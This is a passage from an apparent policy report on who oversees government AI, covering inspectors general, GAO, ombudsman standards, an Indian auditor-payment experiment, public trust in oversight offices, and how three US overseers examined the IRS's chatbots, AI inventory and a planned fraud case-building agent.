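The White House left some inspectors general in place, including the one at Homeland Security, whose office later complained to Congress about the department's obstruction, so surviving the dismissals wasn't a sign of docility. The effect on everyone still in post probably matters more. They now know that the president can dismiss them unlawfully and that a court may not reverse it, and no one can measure how many findings they have softened as a result.

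When the new financial year began on 1 October 2025, the White House budget office also withheld funds from the council that inspectors general share. The council trains their staff, sets standards and runs websites for many of their offices. Several inspectors general lost their websites, including the pages where whistleblowers could report wrongdoing. The budget office released part of the money in November, after two senior Republican senators objected.

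This was perhaps easier than the dismissals, because the budget office didn't need to accuse anyone or fill any vacancies, and few members of the public had heard of the council. For AI, losing a reporting page might do more damage than it seems to, since the staff who run a model are often the only people who can see its faults.

### GAO

GAO is much harder for a president to control. The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, and Congress can remove them only by impeachment or by a joint resolution on grounds such as neglect of duty or permanent disability. A joint resolution needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, so neither branch can easily use one alone. Congress has never removed a Comptroller General.

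In May 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which had already sent staff into the IRS and many other agencies, told GAO that it wanted to assign a team there. GAO refused, saying that it belonged to the legislative branch and that the president's orders didn't apply to it. An advocate embedded in an executive agency could not have refused on those grounds. The refusal also left GAO free to audit DOGE's access to government computer systems without appearing to have a conflict of interest, as it might have if DOGE staff were working in its offices.

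The more serious threat came from Congress. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut GAO's budget from about $812 million to $415 million. The bill would also have restricted GAO's power to sue the administration for withholding money that Congress had appropriated. GAO had recently found that the administration was unlawfully withholding funds for electric vehicle chargers and had dozens of similar inquiries open. The timing made the cut look like punishment, though some members had long thought GAO too large.

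The Senate proposed to leave the budget alone, and the law that ended the shutdown in November kept it at about $812 million. GAO escaped the cut because the two chambers disagreed, though inflation reduced the value of its budget somewhat. In the mid-1990s, when both chambers wanted savings, they cut GAO's budget by about a quarter in two years.

Losing half its funding would have changed which AI systems GAO could examine. Much of its work is required by law or requested by committees, and that work would have had to come first. The easiest things to cut would have been the audits it starts on its own initiative and its science and technology team, whose engineers are expensive and can easily find other jobs. An office that can no longer test a model could still issue reports on agencies' AI inventories for years.

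GAO has also lacked a permanent head since Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025. He named Orice Williams Brown, his chief operating officer, to act in his place. The president nominates the permanent head and can take as long as he likes. An acting head has the same legal powers as a permanent one but not the 15-year term, so she may be reluctant to start a lawsuit over records if her successor would have to finish it. The vacancy hasn't made GAO noticeably timid, since it published both its criticism of the Medicare pilot and its report on the efficiency programme's access to data in 2026.

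### What Europe recommends for ombudsmen

In 2019 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published standards for ombudsmen called the Venice Principles. They are recommendations that no court enforces directly, but they cover nearly every method US officials used against oversight offices in 2025.

A parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, such as three-fifths or two-thirds, so that the government's supporters usually can't choose alone. The ombudsman's term should be longer than the term of the parliament that elects them. The commission prefers a single term of at least seven years, because an ombudsman who hopes for reappointment has to please whoever decides on it. Parliament should be able to remove the ombudsman only for incapacity or misconduct, and by at least as large a majority as the election required.

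Under the principles, the ombudsman should have a budget large enough for the job and should help draft it. Parliament should not reduce that budget during the year unless it is also cutting the budgets of other state institutions. Auditors may check whether the ombudsman spent the money lawfully but not whether the office chose the right priorities. The ombudsman should also recruit the staff, which would have solved the Taxpayer Advocate's problem with her attorneys.

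A government can get round rules like these through the budget, as happened in Poland. The country's ombudsman, the Commissioner for Human Rights, is established in the constitution and serves a five-year term. In 2015 the outgoing parliament elected Adam Bodnar to the post, and a new majority came to power soon afterwards. Bodnar asked for a large budget increase for 2016, but parliament gave him less than his office had received the year before. He later challenged several of the government's laws.

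The rule against cuts during the year would not have helped Bodnar, because parliament made the cut in the ordinary annual budget. He would have had to rely on the vaguer principle that the budget be adequate, and a finance committee can always say that it is. A stricter rule could fix the budget for several years, or tie it to the budget of the bodies the ombudsman oversees. Under the second option, if a benefits ministry replaced half its staff with software and its running costs fell, the ombudsman's budget would fall too, even though the ombudsman would have new software to check.

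Bodnar's term expired in September 2020, and the two chambers of parliament couldn't agree on a successor. The law let him stay until they did, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck that rule down in April 2021. By then the governing majority had chosen most of the tribunal's judges. The chambers agreed on Marcin Wiącek that July. Requiring broad agreement keeps a majority from installing its favourite, but it also makes vacancies more likely. A law that requires a qualified majority therefore also needs a secure rule about who runs the office while the post is vacant.

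### Paying auditors from a common pool

Most of this evidence comes from single cases, which can't show how much an overseer's findings depend on who pays. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this with a randomised experiment on factory pollution in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the customer.

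The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

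Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making up numbers that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly for the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories in the new system also polluted less, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. The biggest polluters accounted for most of this reduction, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate figures.

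The design doesn't show how much each change contributed. Random assignment and the central pool removed the auditor's reason to please the factory, and the repeat measurements made it risky to report a false number. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less than the 80%.

More inspection alone isn't enough either. In a later experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists had the regulator roughly double its inspections at randomly chosen factories. Inspectors found more violations, but average emissions hardly changed, mainly because the regulator had already been using its judgement to target the worst polluters. If an audit office won a larger budget for overseeing AI and spent it on random visits to agencies, the results might be similarly disappointing.

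The lesson about payment applies most directly to private firms that audit AI. If an agency's supplier chooses and pays the firm that tests its fraud model, the firm has the same incentive as the old auditors in Gujarat. A government could instead charge each agency a fee for every system it uses, give the money to the national audit office, and let it assign the testers. Repeat checks would also be practical for some systems. A second team could put the same 200 questions to a tax chatbot in the same week, or rerun a sample of held returns through the filter, and compare its results with the first team's.

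Other parts of the Gujarat approach transfer less well to government AI. The Gujarat engineers could remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. No law limits the share of honest taxpayers whose refunds a model may hold, so two careful auditors could agree on the figures and still disagree about whether the model had failed. Random assignment also requires many auditors with similar skills, and it would often send someone who had never seen the agency's data. That hardly matters when measuring a smokestack, but it could ruin the audit of a tax database with misleading field names.

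The bigger difference is that in Gujarat the state wanted the truth about private factories, and a factory could not cut the central pool that paid the auditors. When a tax agency or a benefits ministry runs the AI system, the state is being audited, and it also decides how much goes into the pool. A common pool would protect an auditor from the managers of one fraud model, but it would not have protected Bodnar from the parliament that set his budget.

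## Whether the public knows and trusts the office

A secure budget and a protected head are of limited use to an overseer that the public ignores. The newly married woman whose refund is on hold because of the fraud model may never have heard of the Taxpayer Advocate Service. If she has, she may see no point in complaining to one part of the IRS about another, or may worry that a complaint will draw attention to her. If the office investigates and tells her the model is fair to people who change their names, she may not believe it.

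People tend to use "lack of trust" for three problems that need different remedies: not knowing the office exists, being afraid to use it, and doubting its findings. Publicity could reach someone who has never heard of the office, but it wouldn't reassure someone who is afraid to use it. A promise of confidentiality might reassure her, but it wouldn't convince her that the findings are honest.

AI makes all of these problems more serious. A taxpayer whose refund is merely late has less reason to look for help than one who spots a wrong figure in a letter, so she may never discover an office she didn't already know about. An office that relies on complaints then doesn't learn of the problem, and the agency may take the lack of complaints as a sign that its model works.

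Few people can check a technical reassurance themselves. The woman could ask her employer whether it reported her wages on time, but she can't find out whether the model makes more mistakes about people who recently changed their surnames. She has to decide whether to trust the person who tells her, and one of the few things she can see about that person is who employs them.

### Finding the office

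The IRS's *2018 Total Taxpayers Study* was a questionnaire for 1,000 taxpayers, meant partly to update the national estimate of how many people know about the Taxpayer Advocate Service. An estimate that old would be a poor guide now. People who recognise the name in a survey also may not think of the office when a computer delays their refund.

The evidence is better on how people find an ombudsman. *Trusting the middle-man* (Creutzfeldt, 2016) surveyed 3,190 people who had recently used one of 14 ombudsman and dispute resolution schemes in the UK, Germany and France. Among users of the UK's public-sector ombudsmen, 27% had heard of the scheme from the body they were complaining about and 25% from an internet search. Agencies are therefore among the main ways people learn about the offices that oversee them. If a benefits ministry replaced its decision letters with a chatbot that didn't mention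 the ombudsman, it could cut off many complaints.

The people who did find an ombudsman were not representative of the public. About 63% of the respondents were men, their average age was over 50, and about half of those in the UK had a degree. Creutzfeldt does not generalise from them to all users. But if they are at all typical of users, an ombudsman who waits for complaints will hear least from some of the people who depend most on benefit systems.

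Even professionals can be unaware of a service that would help their clients. The IRS Independent Office of Appeals, which settles tax disputes out of court, offers mediation and other faster options that could save a taxpayer about 277 days, but they are used in less than 0.25% of the cases it receives. When the Taxpayer Advocate Service spoke to tax practitioners in 2025, several were only vaguely aware of these options, and none could recall the IRS recommending one.

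### Deciding to complain

Many people don't answer the IRS even when it is about to charge them more tax. In fiscal year 2025, 64% of audited taxpayers with incomes under $50,000 failed to respond, up from 47% two years earlier. Among those with incomes of at least $10 million, 0.4% failed to respond. Some who didn't respond may have moved, misunderstood the letter or had no defence. Few of them seem likely to write to an oversight office instead.

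This silence can make a selection model look better than it is. Over the same two years, the share of low-income audits that ended with no change to the tax fell from 11.6% to 2.9%. The National Taxpayer Advocate warns that the IRS must make sure the drop comes from choosing better whom to audit, not from selecting people who are unlikely to reply. An office that counted complaints would have trouble telling which of these caused the drop.

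Advocates have the right to keep a taxpayer's contact with them secret, which should help people who fear retaliation. But they give notice of their independence at the first meeting, so people who are too suspicious to arrange a meeting don't receive it.

People may be more willing to complain if they expect the office to act on the cause. Creutzfeldt found that users of the UK's public-sector ombudsmen cared a great deal about preventing the same problem from happening to others, while relatively few wanted money. The married woman might report the surname fault even after her refund arrived, but probably not if the office would close her file because she had been paid.

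### Doubts about the IRS Independent Office of Appeals

The IRS Independent Office of Appeals shows how hard it can be for an office inside an agency to convince people that it is independent. It has to persuade taxpayers that one group of IRS employees will judge another group's work fairly. Its officers estimate how a dispute would turn out in court and settle accordingly. If an officer thought a taxpayer had a 40% chance of winning a $10,000 dispute, the taxpayer might settle by paying about $6,000. Appeals reviews individual decisions and does not oversee AI systems.

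According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), IRS guidance from 2012 rests on the premise that its Appeals office must be impartial "both in fact and in appearance". A House committee reported in the 2015–16 Congress that some taxpayers did not trust the office's review to be truly independent, as quoted by the National Taxpayers Union (2022), a taxpayers' campaign group. Congress added the word "Independent" to the office's name in 2019.

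The new name did not end doubts about Appeals. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Most Serious Problem #10* (2024) warned that people who doubted Appeals might choose expensive litigation instead. Appeals was again among the ten most serious problems in the Advocate's 2025 report.

Practitioners told the Advocate's office that appeals officers sometimes say their "hands are tied". The officers explain that the IRS's lawyers or a technical specialist must approve any settlement outside a range that the taxpayer never sees. In one case an officer refused to settle after the lawyers advised against any concession, and the taxpayer went to the Tax Court. The lawyers then settled the case on terms that Appeals could have offered.

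The practitioners also doubted the officers' background and training. Many officers come from other parts of the IRS, and they don't need a law degree. One officer reportedly said that a dispute about proof of expenses carried no litigation risk because the lawyers had said so.

Other critics object to the cases that reach Appeals and the questions it may consider:

- CPA Practice Advisor's *A Matter of Balance* complains that IRS enforcement staff send Appeals cases they have not properly developed. An appeals officer may then have to build the IRS's case before judging it.
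- International Tax Review's *Resolving disputes in IRS Appeals* criticises a rule that limits the issues Appeals will consider. Part of the justification is that senior officials have already approved the regulations and guidance in question, but Appeals is supposed to be independent of those officials too. An agency could use the same reasoning to stop its appeals office from questioning a fraud model that its leaders had approved.

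Delay adds to the suspicion, because a taxpayer who has heard nothing for six months can't easily tell whether the office is biased or just slow. The number of appeals officers fell from 890 in fiscal year 2024 to 645 in August 2025, and the average officer's caseload rose from 28.5 to 49. Cases that had not gone to court took 337 days on average, and more than half of that time passed before an officer could start substantive work.

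The evidence for actual interference is thin. It comes from conversations with practitioners in August and September 2025 rather than a survey, and nobody counted how often the lawyers dictated a result. Practitioners also represent one side. The lawyers in the Tax Court case may have settled because they learned something new during the litigation. Still, the evidence shows that some experienced users doubt the office, and their advice probably influences whether clients appeal.

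### What the Advocate asked for

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #4* gives the IRS's replies to the Advocate's eight recommendations. Five of these exchanges are the most relevant to trust.

| What the Advocate recommended | How the IRS replied |
|---|---|
| State in the staff manual that officers develop settlements independently and that outside input is only advice | Existing and recent guidance already covers this |
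| Record when officers seek outside advice, and automatically give taxpayers a redacted copy of the memo explaining the settlement | No; disclosing lawyers' advice could discourage frankness, though the policy on memos is under review |
| Get the taxpayer's consent before IRS lawyers or enforcement staff attend a conference | Managers must approve attendance in all but the largest cases, and taxpayers get notice, but their consent isn't required |
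| Train officers every year in judging litigation risk, and count the training in their appraisals | Recurring training is under consideration |
| Publish binding time limits from protest to conference | No for the stages before Appeals; Appeals tracks its own stages internally |

The Taxpayer Advocate Service counts seven of the eight recommendations as partially adopted, which seems generous. On time limits, for example, the IRS refused half the request and promised only to keep looking for ways to streamline the rest. Such replies can raise the Advocate's acceptance rate without changing much for taxpayers.

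The IRS rejected only the recommendation on disclosure, which would have most helped taxpayers judge Appeals for themselves. Appeals already sends the memo to the enforcement staff whose decision it reviewed. CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate* reports that the IRS will share the memo with taxpayers on request, but that is little use to those who don't know the memo exists. In the same article, the Advocate, Erin Collins, argues that people accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they understand the reasons for it.

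She also asked Congress to require taxpayers' consent before the lawyers could attend and to let Appeals hire its own attorneys. Fox Rothschild's *Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act Title VI IRS Independent Office of Appeals* (2026) lists authority to hire attorneys as the first provision on Appeals in the Crapo and Wyden bill. Earlier criticism did lead to one clear change. Taxpayers now have a right to an in-person conference, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #10*. This makes Appeals easier to reach, but taxpayers still can't see who advised their appeals officer before the meeting.

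Working inside the IRS has not stopped Collins from making these criticisms. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate Releases 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) carries a notice that her views are her own and may not reflect the IRS's position. She isn't wholly disinterested, since she wants authority to hire attorneys for her own office too. But her independence may be easier to believe in than that of Appeals, because she publishes her disagreements with the IRS while Appeals negotiates in private.

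### Whether people trust outsiders more

An ombudsman outside the agency avoids many of the complaints about Appeals, but that doesn't guarantee trust. In Creutzfeldt's survey, 12.4% of people who had used the UK's public-sector ombudsmen said they had confidence in them, and 55.7% said they had none. For UK schemes that handle complaints about private companies, such as banks and energy suppliers, 50.7% had confidence. *A voice for change*, an article that builds on the survey, reports that 316 of the 588 public-sector respondents had used the Local Government Ombudsman and the rest had used the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman.

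Complaint outcomes probably explain much of the gap. Only 10.4% of the public-sector users reported an outcome in their favour, against 66.4% for the private-sector schemes, excluding the very large Financial Ombudsman Service. Creutzfeldt cautions that the complaints differ in kind and that upset people may be more likely to answer a survey. The figures cover people who had brought a complaint, many of whom had just lost, so they are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks of ombudsmen.

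Ombudsmen told Creutzfeldt that users care only about winning. She disagrees, and a comparison of private-sector schemes in the UK and Germany gives her some support:

| Private-sector schemes | Outcome in the user's favour | User very willing to accept the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 62% | 49% |
| Germany | 66% | 76% |

German users won only slightly more often but were much more willing to accept the result. Creutzfeldt suggests this is because German ombudsmen are retired judges with lawyers on their staff, so their decisions carry some of the authority of the law. National attitudes and the types of dispute could also explain it. Independent funding probably doesn't explain it, since energy industry associations help fund one of the German schemes. Users may not know who funds a scheme, or may care more about how staff treat them.

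Ombudsmen may also disappoint people by being impartial. In *What do we expect from an ombudsman*, Creutzfeldt analysed responses from 2,775 users in Germany and the UK and found that people wanted ombudsmen to be interpreters, advocates, allies and instruments. An ombudsman can explain a decision but is not supposed to take the complainant's side. The Taxpayer Advocate Service is supposed to take the taxpayer's side, so it meets some of these expectations better, even though it is inside the IRS.

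A case advocate who gets a woman her $3,000 refund may earn more of her trust than any report could. But her trust would be weak evidence about the fraud model, because she might reasonably assume that the office had dealt with the surname fault when it had only released her money. Conversely, an ombudsman who investigates a benefit system thoroughly and correctly finds against a complainant may lose her trust.

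Most people never deal with an audit office, and a taxpayer would probably learn of GAO's work on a fraud model from the news, if at all. This matters most when GAO reports that a model is sound, because few of the people affected will have experience with GAO to help them decide whether to believe the finding.

### What research on government AI leaves out

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that most people are sceptical of AI in government. Respondents to the OECD's 2025 Trust Survey rated how likely agencies were to meet six expectations when using AI, including keeping humans in charge of critical decisions, being open about its use and treating people fairly. None of the six concerned who should check whether agencies met these expectations.

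*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,200 people on police use of AI. The experiment varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI used the tool, and whether it targeted the public or looked for misconduct by officers. It tests how trust depends on the institution using AI, but not on the institution overseeing it.

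No study appears to compare trust in an embedded advocate, an ombudsman and an audit office when each reports on the same government AI system. Researchers could fairly easily run one by showing people the same findings about a fraud model and varying which office signed them. For each office, half the participants could read that the model was fair, and half that it wrongly held the refunds of people who had changed their names.

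How much the public trusts each office relative to the others might well depend on whether the office finds the agency's model fair or faulty. People have more reason to doubt an insider who says the model is fair, since the agency would like that answer, than one who says it is faulty. An embedded advocate could therefore be nearly as convincing as an outsider when she criticises the agency, as Collins does with Appeals, but much less convincing when she clears it.

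## The US tax agency's AI as examined by three overseers

In 2025 and 2026, the National Taxpayer Advocate, TIGTA and GAO reported on work that the IRS now does partly with AI. The Advocate works inside the IRS, TIGTA belongs to the IRS's parent department, and GAO answers to Congress, so their reports show what overseers in different positions noticed about the same agency. The Advocate counted people waiting for refunds, TIGTA tested a chatbot, and GAO tried to find out how much AI the IRS had.

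### The Advocate and the people waiting

By law, the National Taxpayer Advocate's annual report must identify the ten most serious problems taxpayers faced that year. AI appears in none of the ten headings in her 2025 report. The closest is the third, under which she concluded that the IRS does not accurately measure the quality of its telephone service. The IRS increasingly uses software to answer taxpayers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS counted nearly 25 million sessions with its voicebots and chatbots in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million a year earlier.

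Her evidence was more recent than GAO's. She took figures on delayed refunds from an IRS database on 6 January 2026 and published them later that month, while GAO's March 2026 report describes the IRS's AI as of June 2025.

One of the delays she criticised affected people who had reported identity theft to the IRS, who waited nearly two years for it to resolve their cases. In her 2023 report she had called a wait of almost 19 months "unconscionable", and the IRS had agreed to speed up. A year later she recommended that it stop moving the staff who handle these cases to telephone duty until the average time to resolve a case fell to 90 days. Voicebots could reduce the need to move staff if they answered callers' questions properly, but the IRS would need a better measure of telephone quality to know whether they did.

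The Advocate's count of returns stopped on suspicion of identity theft doesn't show how much of the process is automatic. GAO reports in a footnote that two of the IRS's fraud tools make decisions that no employee reviews first. One pauses a refund when a return looks like identity theft, and an employee then decides whether to release the money. The other decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier flagged as at risk. GAO doesn't say how many refunds the first tool pauses, or how many it pauses wrongly. A reader needs both reports to see that software may be stopping the refunds of people who later go to the Advocate for help.

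### TIGTA and the chatbot

TIGTA asked more narrowly whether the chat tools that the IRS uses in collecting overdue tax helped people effectively and efficiently. Its report, *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), covers an automated chatbot and a live chat in which IRS employees type the replies. TIGTA conducted the audit between August 2024 and September 2025 and published the results in June 2026.

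In March 2025 the auditors tested the chatbot much as a taxpayer would use it. They followed 206 routes through its menus and found 29 inadequate responses, including broken links and a link to a form with no instructions for filling it in. They also tried 53 keywords and questions in the search box, and the chatbot failed to recognise or poorly answered 44 of them. It didn't recognise the term "debit card", and it responded to some terms with computer code. The Spanish version had no search box.

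These are the failures of an older kind of chatbot. IRS officials told TIGTA that the chatbot doesn't use generative AI and bases its answers on topics fixed in advance. A modern language model would be unlikely to misunderstand "debit card", but it could give a fluent, wrong answer about a penalty. An auditor who checked only whether it had recognised the question would miss that error. To audit a newer chatbot, TIGTA would need people who know the tax rules to check its answers.

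The audit found that IRS statistics showed one employee handling 603 live chats at the same time, although the system allowed no more than three. IRS managers agreed that the figure was wrong. IRS technicians thought that employees might be leaving finished chats open, which would inflate the recorded length of each chat. In July 2025 they asked the vendor to find the error, but it was still unexplained in December. The IRS had meanwhile lowered the limit to one chat at a time, but its statistics for that autumn still showed employees with as many as 11.

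Despite the bad data, TIGTA did find a real problem. It read transcripts for 40 employees whose figures suggested overlapping chats and found that 24 (60%) had worked on several chats at once. Because TIGTA selected employees this way, the 60% doesn't apply to the whole staff. Half of those 24 had at least one chat open with a taxpayer whose identity they had verified, which creates a risk of sending one person's tax details to another.

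TIGTA found that the IRS had never assessed the effectiveness of its chat tools, though the agency had credited chatbots with reducing demand on its telephones and made live chat permanent in June 2025. TIGTA calculated that 46% of chats in 2023 and 2024 were resolved, counting people who gave up before reaching an employee as unresolved. The IRS excludes those people, which raises the figure to 58%. It also counts a chat as resolved if the employee sent the taxpayer to another part of the agency. TIGTA warned that the totals may include some chats twice.

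Taxpayers could have supplied some of the missing evidence. The chatbot ended its sessions by asking whether the information had been useful, and thanked people for answers that would "help improve our service". When TIGTA asked for those answers, officials said they didn't collect or review them.

TIGTA told IRS managers about the chatbot's faults in June 2025, three months after the tests and a year before the public report. People who clicked broken links before the report came out had more to gain from this private warning than from the report. The IRS later said it had fixed the links and the inadequate answers.

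IRS managers accepted all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and said they had already carried out four. For some of the others, they promised very little. For example, when TIGTA recommended correcting the programming error in the IRS's statistics, the IRS agreed, but committed only to look for the cause, work out what a repair would require and then "make a recommendation".

TIGTA tested chatbots but not voicebots, so its audit doesn't show whether the voicebots give callers correct answers. GAO counted 11 voicebots and two chatbots for the public in the IRS's inventory. One of the voicebots lets taxpayers set up payment plans by telephone.

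### When an audit finds nothing

TIGTA also examined the models that help the IRS choose which returns to audit. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, TIGTA found in 2025 that the current models had led to a high share of audits that ended with no change in the tax. TIGTA considered these audits a waste of IRS resources and thought the agency could use the results of past audits to improve its choices.

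But a falling share of no-change audits can also mean that fewer people are answering the IRS's letters. An audit that nobody answers tends to end with more tax to pay, so a model trained on past audit results might learn to pick people who are unlikely to reply. The model would then look better by TIGTA's measure, even if it was picking people who had moved or couldn't understand the letter. This may not be happening, but an overseer who looked only at the no-change rate couldn't tell.

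### GAO and the inventory

Two House members, Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez, asked GAO to review the IRS's use of AI. GAO examined how the IRS uses AI and how staff cuts might affect its plans, how good the information in its AI use case inventory was, and whether anyone managed the agency's AI as a whole. The review ran from April 2024 to March 2026. GAO compared successive inventories, checked entries for gaps and contradictions, read IRS policies and interviewed officials. It did not test how well the tools worked or verify every entry.

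The inventory listed 126 active use cases in June 2025, up from the 10 that the IRS reported in August 2022. Much of that increase came from better record-keeping. GAO found that 84 of the 126 had begun since June 2022, so 42 were older. If those figures are right, the number of current uses roughly tripled in three years rather than growing twelvefold. More than half of the 126 were still in development.

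The public could see far less than GAO could. The IRS had marked 65 of the uses as sensitive or as research exempt from public reporting, leaving 61 that it could publish. Treasury's next public inventory, released in January 2026, also listed 61 IRS uses by FedScoop's count, but according to GAO, only 25 of the 61 publishable uses from June 2025 appeared as individual entries. The others on the public list were presumably newer uses or older ones under a different description. Officials told GAO that Treasury or the units responsible for the tools had asked to withhold some of the publishable uses. GAO (2026) published details of 57 IRS uses in a supplement.

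The internal inventory had gaps too. It listed none of the several AI tools that IRS criminal investigators had for gathering online information about suspects. An earlier GAO review had found that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS partly with biometric technology, was also missing. The officials responsible for that contract didn't know the company was using AI. About 80% of the uses in the inventory involved a contractor, but in May 2025 the IRS had no plans to search its existing contracts for other uses of AI. It had already bought AI software, listed in the inventory, that could probably do the search.

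GAO and the IRS disagreed about how to count uses of AI. The IRS had built a model to select returns for research audits, and two other units then began using it to select people for ordinary audits. The IRS listed all three uses as one entry in its AI inventory. IRS officials said the uses had a similar goal, but GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. The number of entries can determine how many times anyone checks whether the model is safe.

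By the time GAO raised these points, the team that runs the inventory and helps the rest of the IRS follow the rules on AI had lost over three-quarters of its employees and contract staff. It suspended its quality reviews and began accepting entries with little more than a name and a contact. The IRS's research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI. TIGTA (2025) noted that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the staff cuts. IRS officials told GAO that the cuts could eventually weaken the AI, because fewer auditors conduct fewer audits, and the models that select returns need audit results to learn from.

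The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including ones to plan for the missing skills, check the inventory's entries and find the existing contracts that involve AI. While the IRS had GAO's draft for comment, it published a new AI policy that clarified the rules for contractors and law enforcement, so GAO narrowed one recommendation before publishing the report. The IRS's record on earlier recommendations suggests that carrying these out may take a while. Between July 2023 and May 2024, GAO made 16 recommendations in three reports on several of the IRS's AI applications, and by December 2025 the IRS had implemented two of them.

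### Promises about governance

TIGTA had complained about the inventory first, reporting in November 2024 that the IRS had 68 AI projects and struggled to keep a complete list of them (Shaw, *IRS's AI Work Hard to Track, Watchdog Says*). In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), TIGTA recommended that the IRS speed up work on its new system for governing AI, and the IRS agreed.

Four months later, after federal policy changed, the IRS suspended the two expert groups that reviewed AI uses before deployment. In February 2026 it brought back an expert review, but only for uses it classifies as high-impact. Measuring oversight by the share of recommendations an agency accepts would count the 2024 recommendation as a success, even though much of the review process it was meant to speed up had stopped by the spring.

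TIGTA returned to the subject in September 2026. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that IRS staff said they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI, but four of the five use cases TIGTA looked at had no documents on testing. The staff may well have done the checks competently, but without documents, neither an auditor nor an employee who inherits the model after its designer leaves can tell whether they did.

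The IRS agreed to set standard procedures for these checks. It also promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact AI it was already using, so it had started using some of these systems before it finished assessing them. By then it had hundreds of uses for AI, as Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

### The results side by side

| | National Taxpayer Advocate | TIGTA | GAO |
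|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | 3.6 million late refunds; nearly two years to resolve identity theft victims' cases | A risk of disclosing tax details to the wrong person; no count of people harmed | No count |
| Performance of one tool | IRS measures of telephone quality are inaccurate | The collection chatbot gave 29 inadequate responses on 206 routes and failed on 44 of 53 keywords or questions | Not tested |
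| Management of all the IRS's AI | Not one of her ten problems | Incomplete inventory in 2024; no testing documents for four of five cases in 2026 | 126 active uses, 65 of them outside public reporting; tools missing from the inventory; no one managing AI across the agency |
| Time taken | Published about four months after the fiscal year ended | 22 months for the chat audit | 23 months |
| IRS's reply | Agreed to 47 of 64 recommendations, in full or in part | Agreed to all nine on chat | Agreed to all eight |

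The gaps in the table mostly reflect what each office set out to do. Congress requires the Advocate to identify taxpayers' worst problems, and two members of Congress asked GAO about the IRS's use of AI in general, so neither office should be faulted for not testing a chatbot. TIGTA chose its own subjects and covered both a single tool and the wider management of AI. The three offices never tested the same system, so the table can't show whether an insider or an outsider would find more faults in a given system. It also doesn't include an external ombudsman.

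The year was also unusual. The IRS hired over 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount barely recovered from the previous year's cuts (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). TIGTA found that the cuts were made quickly and that the agency lost many experienced employees (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*). In a more normal year, GAO would probably have found fewer blank fields in the inventory. But the cuts can't explain all the gaps, because TIGTA had found the inventory incomplete before they began.

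The IRS is also only one agency, and it is overseen unusually closely. It has its own taxpayer advocate and an inspector general who covers only tax, and two of its AI uses date from 2008. A state benefits office that bought a fraud model last year may have neither an advocate nor a dedicated inspector general.

### Who would notice a fault in the case-building agent

In November 2026 the IRS described a tool that would be harder to oversee than a menu-driven chatbot. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency is piloting an AI agent for returns that its models have flagged as possible fraud. The agent would read what the taxpayer sends in reply, summarise it, "build a case" and pass it to an employee to decide. Jim Clifford, who is in charge of this work, said that people would always make the judgements. He had no date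 for deploying the tool, but the IRS intends to extend it to other areas if it succeeds.

Clifford also said that the IRS is 99% accurate in stopping attempted refund fraud through identity theft. Kerry Thornhill points out in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) that it isn't clear what the figure measures. If it is the share of fraud that the IRS catches, it doesn't measure how often the IRS stops honest people. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 returns are fraudulent, and that a filter stops 99 of them along with 300 honest ones. It has caught 99% of the fraud, but about three-quarters of the returns it stopped are honest. Honest taxpayers are also the most likely to write back, so the agent would mainly be reading their letters.

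One of them might be the newly married woman with the $3,000 refund. She sends her marriage certificate and a letter from her employer confirming her wages. The agent's summary mentions the certificate but leaves out the letter. An employee with a long queue reads the summary, sees no proof of the wages and keeps the hold in place.

The employee has the best chance of catching the mistake, if the original pages are easy to open and the employee has time to read them. Nobody outside the IRS knows whether employees in the pilot get the originals. Thornhill, who gives a similar omission as an example, notes that it is also unknown whether the IRS keeps the summaries or how it would detect missing information.

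If the employee missed the fault, the Advocate's office would probably be the first overseer to see it, because the woman would still be without her money and would have a reason to ask for help. A case advocate who asked what she had sent would notice that the employer's letter had not affected the decision. This could happen within a few months of the mistake.

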